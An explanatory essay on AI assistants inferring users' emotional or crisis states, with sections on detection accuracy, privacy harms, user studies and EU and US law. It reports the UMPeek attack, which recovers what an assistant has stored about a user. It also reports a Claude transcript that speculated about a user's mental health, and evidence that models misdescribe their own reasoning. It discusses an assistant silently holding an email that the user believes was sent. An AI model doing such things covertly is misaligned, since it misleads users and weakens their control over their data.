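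In the first example, a follow-up question could raise precision from 12% to 68%. Suppose the assistant asks all 11,335 flagged users whether they are thinking about suicide, 80% of those with real signs of planning or intent confirm it, and 5% of the others give an answer that still seems to indicate danger. That leaves 1,080 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. However, 270 people have denied a real danger, so if the assistant drops everyone who says no, the number of misses rises from 150 to 420. It would do better to keep offering support to everyone who says no, while holding back the intrusive responses.

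In an audit by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots adjusted only partly to the level of danger. Nearly all gave a referral in their first reply, whether the user passively wished to be dead or intended to act that day. Compared with a passive wish, a statement of intent led them to keep recommending help through only 1.26 more refusals on average, but it made them much more likely to return to the subject after the user had started talking about medieval history.

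### Safeguards that need no diagnosis

Some precautions don't require guessing the user's state. An assistant could ask everyone to confirm before it sends a resignation, deletes a folder or transfers a large sum. It could also hold every outgoing email for a minute, or keep deleted files for a month.

The threshold rule shows when asking everyone is better than relying on a detector. If a question is worth asking when the probability of regret is above 2%, and users will regret more than 2% of all resignation emails sent through the assistant, the assistant should ask everyone by default. A detector could then help only by identifying users who don't need the question. Asking everyone also means that no group has to answer more questions because a classifier misreads its dialect.

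Mail Goggles, an optional Gmail feature introduced in 2008, asked users to solve sums before sending email late at night on weekends. Because it relied on the time and not the wording, it couldn't mistake capitals for anger or a typing error for drunkenness. The sums also tested something relevant, since someone who can't do simple arithmetic late at night is probably in no state to send a resignation email.

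Joshi and colleagues considered tools that users have to activate inadequate, and argued that continuously analysing what people write would be more helpful. Their own results make that doubtful. If one in 20 late-night emails came from someone drunk, and their better classifier kept the 50% recall and 28% false positive rate it had on new tweets, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct.

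Mail Goggles did nothing about a furious email sent on a weekday afternoon, and an angry but sober person could solve the sums and send the message anyway, unless the pause changed their mind. Confirmation prompts can also fail, because people who frequently see them may start to accept them without reading. An assistant should therefore keep them for actions that are hard to undo.

These safeguards also work less well for distress, because a despairing user may not ask the assistant to do anything that needs confirming. The closest equivalent is to offer everyone help in advance, as Holly Wilcox suggested for ChatGPT's trusted contacts, but ChatGPT would still need to recognise a crisis before alerting anyone.

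## Privacy when an assistant assesses users silently

Silent assessment means inferring a user's mental state without telling the user, and using the result to shape the reply. An assistant does this when it softens its tone without saying why. If it instead asks "Send this now, or hold it until morning?", the user can see that the message triggered a check. People can lose privacy through silent assessment even when the guess about them is right and the response is mild, and the threshold rule in the last section did not account for this harm.

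### What happens to a guess

How much privacy the user loses depends on what the assistant and the company behind it do with the guess. The table uses the example of a guess that the person who wrote the resignation message is drunk.

| Act | Example | If the guess is right | If the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring | The model registers that the user may be drunk | Almost no effect if nothing follows | Almost no effect if nothing follows |
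| Shaping the reply | The assistant suggests waiting until morning | Something the user kept quiet about affects how the assistant treats them | A tired but sober user gets a patronising answer |
| Storing | The system saves a note that the user drinks at night | One evening becomes part of a lasting record | Later replies depend on a mistake that the user can't see |
| Disclosing or reusing | An employer, a relative, the police or an advertiser receives the note | Someone with power over the user learns something private | The user has to persuade other people that the software was wrong |

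A stored guess can also leak without anyone deciding to disclose it. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) introduced UMPeek, an attack that sends a personalised assistant a series of requests and uses its choices to infer what it has stored about the user, without access to the records. UMPeek outperformed earlier attacks and still recovered information when the researchers added defences to the assistant's replies. For example, if an assistant had recorded a drinking problem and stopped suggesting bars, a partner who borrowed the user's phone might work out why.

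Disclosure can begin inside the company that runs the assistant. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read conversations that automated systems have flagged as possible violations of its rules, so a false alarm can lead a stranger to read a private conversation. OpenAI notifies the police if it judges that there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. That flexibility may catch real dangers, but it leaves more to interpretation, and OpenAI could mistake an angry user's exaggeration for a threat.

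An assistant's assessments of its users could be reused for advertising. OpenAI matches advertisements in ChatGPT to the conversation. When it announced them in January 2026, it said they would not appear near sensitive topics such as mental health. To keep that promise, OpenAI needs a system that recognises when a conversation is about mental health, so even a privacy safeguard can depend on assessing what users write.

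A wrong guess is especially hard to correct when the user doesn't know about it. OpenAI lets people appeal against enforcement decisions such as bans, which they are almost certain to notice, but someone who gets a more guarded answer because of a mistaken note has no such decision to appeal against. When OpenAI announced safety summaries, the notes that ChatGPT carries between conversations, it didn't say whether users can read or correct them.

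### Inference without a classifier

If a company promised not to assess its users' emotions, it could avoid running an emotion classifier or saving labels, but the model that writes the replies would probably still represent the user's state internally.

Researchers keep finding such representations. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) decoded 13 user attributes from the internal activity of three openly available models. The researchers could decode the attributes almost as well after compressing that activity heavily, which suggests that a company could store a detailed picture of a user in little space. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found a similar internal arrangement of emotions across eight datasets in five languages.

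Sofroniew and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps two sets of emotion patterns in a dialogue, one for the emotion of whoever is speaking and one for that of the other party. Neither set is specific to users or assistants, since nearly the same patterns appeared when the researchers relabelled the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model probably learned to track emotions without anyone having to add a feature for monitoring users, because tracking them helps to predict what people say next in the human writing it was trained on.

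The same researchers trained a probe to read a character's emotion from the model's activity even when the character was hiding it. Choosing among 15 emotions, the probe identified the hidden one 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. This is not evidence that Claude can detect emotions that a user hides, because each scenario began with a description of the character's emotional state, and on ordinary documents the passages that triggered the probe most strongly contained little discernible emotion.

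A model can also speculate about a user's mental health without being asked. In one of the test transcripts, a simulated user mixed up technical terms and complained that an algorithm was returning blue values. Before replying, Claude considered in its reasoning whether the user had symptoms affecting their perception. This speculation might have been useful if the user had been a real person who was unwell, but a programmer who was only tired might not have welcomed it.

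Users can't reliably learn what an assistant has inferred about them by asking it. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* found that probes could identify the emotion in a user's message more accurately from a model's internal activity than the model did in its written answer. The gap was smaller in larger models, so it may be small in current ones.

A company could hardly promise that its model infers nothing about users' emotions, because the model needs some of those inferences to understand what users write. It has to recognize that "my dog died this morning" is sad news in order to answer sensibly. Reichman and colleagues could alter a model's internal perception of emotion while preserving the meaning of the text, so a developer might be able to dampen that perception, but the model could then fail to detect that a user is in danger. Companies can make more useful promises not to run a separate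 mood classifier, save mood labels, or pass an inferred state to advertisers or employers, and an auditor could check whether they keep them.

### Showing people the model's picture of them

In the study behind *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 19 people asked a chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. For two of the tasks, a panel beside the chat showed what the model had inferred about them. After six turns, the model's guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over whole conversations, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

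Some participants had not realised that the chatbot formed any impression of them. Five found this uncomfortable, and seven worried about their privacy. Six thought it partly resembled how people deal with each other, which one of them found reassuring. But participants strongly wanted to see the impression (an average of 6.11 on a 7-point scale) and to use the controls for changing it (6.00). One said that if the impression was always there, they would rather see and adjust it than have it be invisible.

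The display also revealed differences in treatment that users would otherwise have missed. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set his socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. When the researchers made the same change in a separate test, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii. A display of inferred mood could be useful in the same way, because a user who saw "distressed" beside an unusually brief answer could correct the label and ask again.

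That remains a guess, because nobody in the study saw an inference about their emotions. Most participants were students or researchers. People who are less comfortable with technology, or who really are distressed, might react differently to seeing a percentage beside the word.

### Surveys and interviews about emotion inference

Nazanin Andalibi, Kat Roemmich and their colleagues at the University of Michigan have done much of the research on how people feel about software that infers emotions. Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 adult social media users in the United States for *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* and found that they regarded emotions as intimate and open to manipulation. The 15 US workers Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed for *Emotion AI at Work* saw emotion inference by employers as a deep violation of privacy.

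*Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, a summary of this research programme, reports that people found even accurate inferences about their emotions uncomfortable and a threat to their agency.

*Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, by Roemmich and Andalibi, reports how two US samples judged 56 scenarios. One sample had 300 people and was nationally representative by sex, age and race. The other had 385 people, made up of people of colour, people of minority genders and people with mental illness. The scenarios combined two settings, two kinds of data (images or video, and speech or text) and 14 purposes.

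Judgements were generally unfavourable and varied with the purpose. At work, people were more positive about group-level mental health support and improving safety, and more negative about medical diagnosis. In healthcare, they judged all but one purpose more negatively, including purposes that served the patient's care. The second sample was more concerned about privacy than the first but more positive about purposes that could improve support or access to care.

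In every scenario, participants were told to assume that the person had consented and that the information would stay confidential. The study therefore can't show how much difference consent makes, but it does show that many people still disapprove of some purposes even with consent.

UMSI News' *Feeling unheard* (2025) describes a similar result across a larger set of situations. In a survey of nearly 600 people in the United States, comfort was low in all 11 contexts, which included job interviews, cars, social media and children's toys. It was highest in healthcare.

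These people were judging technology that most had probably never knowingly encountered, and none of the studies focused on chat assistants. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) came closer to that setting in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*. They built a program that analysed the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users and showed them what an LLM could infer. Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, and the program added as many as six more that it flagged as sensitive, which gave 215 ratings in total.

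The participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 3.97 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Inferences they considered inaccurate made them uncomfortable much more often than those they considered accurate. They were uncomfortable with 22 of the roughly 34 they thought were inaccurate (about two-thirds), compared with 15 of the 166 they thought were accurate (9%).

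Some of the mistakes would also affect guesses about mood. When one participant pasted in a job description, the program treated its details as facts about that participant, and it turned another's one-off request into a lasting habit. A system could similarly attribute the anger in a pasted complaint to the user, or label someone a heavy drinker after one bad night.

Participants' comfort varied widely with who used an inference and for what purpose. Average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to target them, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to personalise actions taken on the user's behalf. One participant feared that advertisers would exploit people's weak points. Each question paired a recipient with a particular use, so the ratings can't show whether participants objected to the recipient or the use.

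The study is weak evidence of how people feel about silent mood assessment. Its participants were mostly young and very familiar with AI, and many of the inferences were about subjects such as interests and goals. The researchers also showed participants every inference and the messages behind it, whereas a silent assessment is hidden from the user. One participant who was happy for ChatGPT to use professional information thought that nobody should have access to their "personal life or rants".

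### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Breaking the Act's prohibitions can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

Whether the ban applies to a chat assistant depends on the data it uses. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data on a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. In their examples, the ban covers a system that infers emotions from keystrokes, or the way a person types, but not one that infers them from written text to describe the tone of an article.

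An employer's assistant could therefore infer that the employee was furious from the words of the resignation message, but not from how fast or hard they typed it. The Commission's example is about an article rather than a private message, but the text of a private message isn't biometric either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also interprets the guidelines as excluding written text in general.

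The exclusion of text may not last, because the ban itself doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission took that limit from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", for consistency. Its guidelines don't bind the courts, so a court could decide that a ban on inferring emotions covers text as well. The changes to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, in the Digital Omnibus package, didn't alter the ban or the definition.

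The guidelines don't count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, so a system may detect a driver's tiredness. Drunkenness, which they don't mention, is arguably also a physical state. But a system that detects burnout or depression at work is still banned if it uses biometric data, because the Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that signs of pain or fatigue can look like emotions, and that the guidelines leave unclear whether detecting a mood counts as detecting an emotion.

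The ban applies only in work and education, so a call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger but not its employees'. For other uses, the Act classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk and requires the organisations using them to inform the people affected. But both rules rely on the same biometric definition, so a company whose chatbot infers anger only from a customer's wording has no duty under them to tell the customer.

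### Health data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies to text. It defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals their health status. Organisations may not use such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

An inference can quite easily count as health data under EU law. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy were health data because a probable link to the customer's own health was enough, even though customers might have been buying for someone else. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that the restrictions on sensitive data apply whether or not the information revealed is correct.

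On that reasoning, a saved label such as "possible suicidal intent" is very likely health data, and a company couldn't avoid the rules by arguing that its detector is often wrong. The label "annoyed" is probably not health data. A record of one drunken evening is harder to classify, but a record of heavy drinking every night would suggest alcohol dependence. But both cases were about shopping and browsing, and no court appears to have decided whether a temporary pattern inside a language model counts as use of health data.

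The GDPR's exceptions for using health data suit crisis detection rather badly. A company can ask for explicit consent, but many people who later need help will have ignored the request. The GDPR also lets organisations use health data to protect someone's life if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, but it is hard to argue that someone typing coherent messages is incapable. National law could provide a clearer basis.

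People also have the right to see the personal data a company holds about them and to have errors corrected. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court treated an examiner's comments on an exam script as the candidate's personal data, so a stored assessment of a user's mood would presumably qualify. But someone who doesn't suspect that the assessment exists is unlikely to ask for it.

### US state laws

Some US states require companies to look for suicidal statements. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol that includes a similar referral, and to publish its details. Neither law requires operators to get the user's permission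 for detection.

Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for detection. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year and to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals will include false alarms and exclude misses, so it won't measure how often the detectors are right.

The laws also don't cover every assistant. California's law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service. A tool that only drafts and sends email would probably be exempt, even if a user typed a suicidal message into it.

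Privacy law can restrict silent assessments. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, generally covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it seldom applies to a consumer chatbot. Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) fills part of this gap by protecting information about a consumer's mental health, even if a company inferred it from non-health data by machine learning. The company needs consent to collect such information unless it is necessary for a product or service the consumer requested, and separate consent to share it.

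A company can probably satisfy both kinds of law if it detects a suicidal statement, shows a helpline number and discards the result. Its legal position would be much weaker if it kept the result as part of a profile. A stricter 2025 Illinois law forbids licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states.

### Whether silence is justified

The main argument for silent assessment is that people assess each other this way all the time. A good colleague who hears strain in someone's voice speaks more gently, and nobody expects them to announce it first. Announcing the guess can also make things worse. "You seem drunk" insults a sober user, and "you seem angry" could irritate a calm one. Someone who has hinted at despair may withdraw if the assistant names it too bluntly. A notice before every small change of tone would make conversations exhausting.

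A colleague who often mistakes directness for anger misjudges only the people they meet, but a widely used model with the same fault can misjudge any user who writes that way. Studies of African American Vernacular English suggest that such errors can fall mainly on one group. A company can also keep its inferences indefinitely and combine them with months of other conversations, whereas a colleague will forget most of what they noticed. The *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) calls continuous, mass-scale emotion inference without meaningful consent an invasion of privacy and a danger to society.

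People can also challenge a colleague by asking "Why are you talking to me like that?" They usually get some kind of answer, and the colleague may apologise. A chatbot will answer too, but the dashboard's designers cite evidence that LLMs are highly unreliable at describing how they arrived at their output. Its explanation could be plausible but unrelated to the real cause.

These objections are weak when the assistant only makes a sentence slightly gentler, because the user can read and judge it. They are much stronger when the assistant stores or discloses its guess, or changes what it does without telling the user, who then can't work around the change. If it silently holds the resignation email until morning, the user believes Dana has already received it. If it leaves out information because the user seems unstable, the user may take the answer as complete.

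Even changes of tone bother some people. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues found visible recommendations less intrusive than a chatbot that changed how it talked, which the participant described as "when it gets creepy". If an assistant has softened its tone and the user asks about it, the assistant should at least say so and offer to stop.

### Notice, consent, deletion and asking

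A company could make these assessments much less silent, without interrupting conversations, by giving users one general notice in plain words. The notice might explain that the assistant may adjust its tone or suggest a delay if they seem upset, and that the company doesn't save these guesses. Monteiro and colleagues' results suggest that this would help, because participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. Average comfort was 1.74 for the 23 surprising ones and 3.17 for the 12 unsurprising ones. Both groups are small, though, and the unsurprising inferences may have been milder in other ways.

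Any notice to users should cover the assistant's guesses about them as well as their messages. Andalibi and co-authors (2025) reviewed technical proposals for protecting privacy in emotion inference and found that they focused on how sensitive the input data is and neglected how sensitive the output is. For example, a company could encrypt every message and still keep a list of users it believes are depressed.

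Telling users that they are being assessed can also change what they write. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi warn that workers under emotional surveillance may perform the emotions their employer expects, and some students in Vancouver, Washington, learned to get around their school's monitoring software. A user who hides their distress after being told may miss out on help. But not telling users so that they will reveal more takes advantage of their ignorance, and those who find out may stop confiding in the assistant.

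Opt-in consent suits the more intrusive features, such as long-term mood records, automatic delays for late-night email and alerts to a friend. It suits crisis recognition less well, because few people sign up for help with a crisis they don't expect, and New York and California require some chatbots to detect suicidal statements anyway. Consent also means little when refusing is risky. An employee may worry about how it looks to decline stress monitoring by the company's assistant, so limiting what the employer can do with the result would protect them better than a consent form.

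Short retention suits guesses about a user's state because they become less accurate the longer a system keeps them. Anger and drunkenness usually pass within hours, and Glasner and colleagues found that suicidal thoughts among Sona's users can fade within weeks. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study also wanted information to expire after a task if it was useful only for that task.

Deleting an assistant's guess about a user's state does little for privacy if the company keeps the conversation, because a newer model could make the same inference again, perhaps more accurately. A promise about retention therefore has to cover the text too. But if the company deletes every conversation immediately, clinicians can't check them for cases the assistant missed. Keeping a sample from users who consent would be a reasonable compromise, though people in crisis may be less likely to consent.

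If a company keeps notes about users' states, users should be able to see the evidence behind each note, correct the note and restrict its use. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to reply that the chatbot was wrong and that she had asked only once. But the notes shouldn't be in plain view, because a parent or violent partner who shares the computer could see "possible suicidal thoughts" on the screen.

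Asking the user directly reveals the assistant's guess and lets them correct it, but the answer can be more sensitive than the guess. A user who replies "Yes, I've been drinking" confirms what the assistant only suspected, and the reply stays in the chat history. For the resignation email, the assistant can avoid this by asking about the action instead of the person. If it asks "Send it now, or at nine?", a furious, drunk or despairing user can wait without explaining why, and a calm one can answer with a single tap. In a possible suicidal crisis, the assistant needs more information to respond well, so it should ask plainly. If someone else might see the answer, it should tell the user beforehand, even though some people will then say less.
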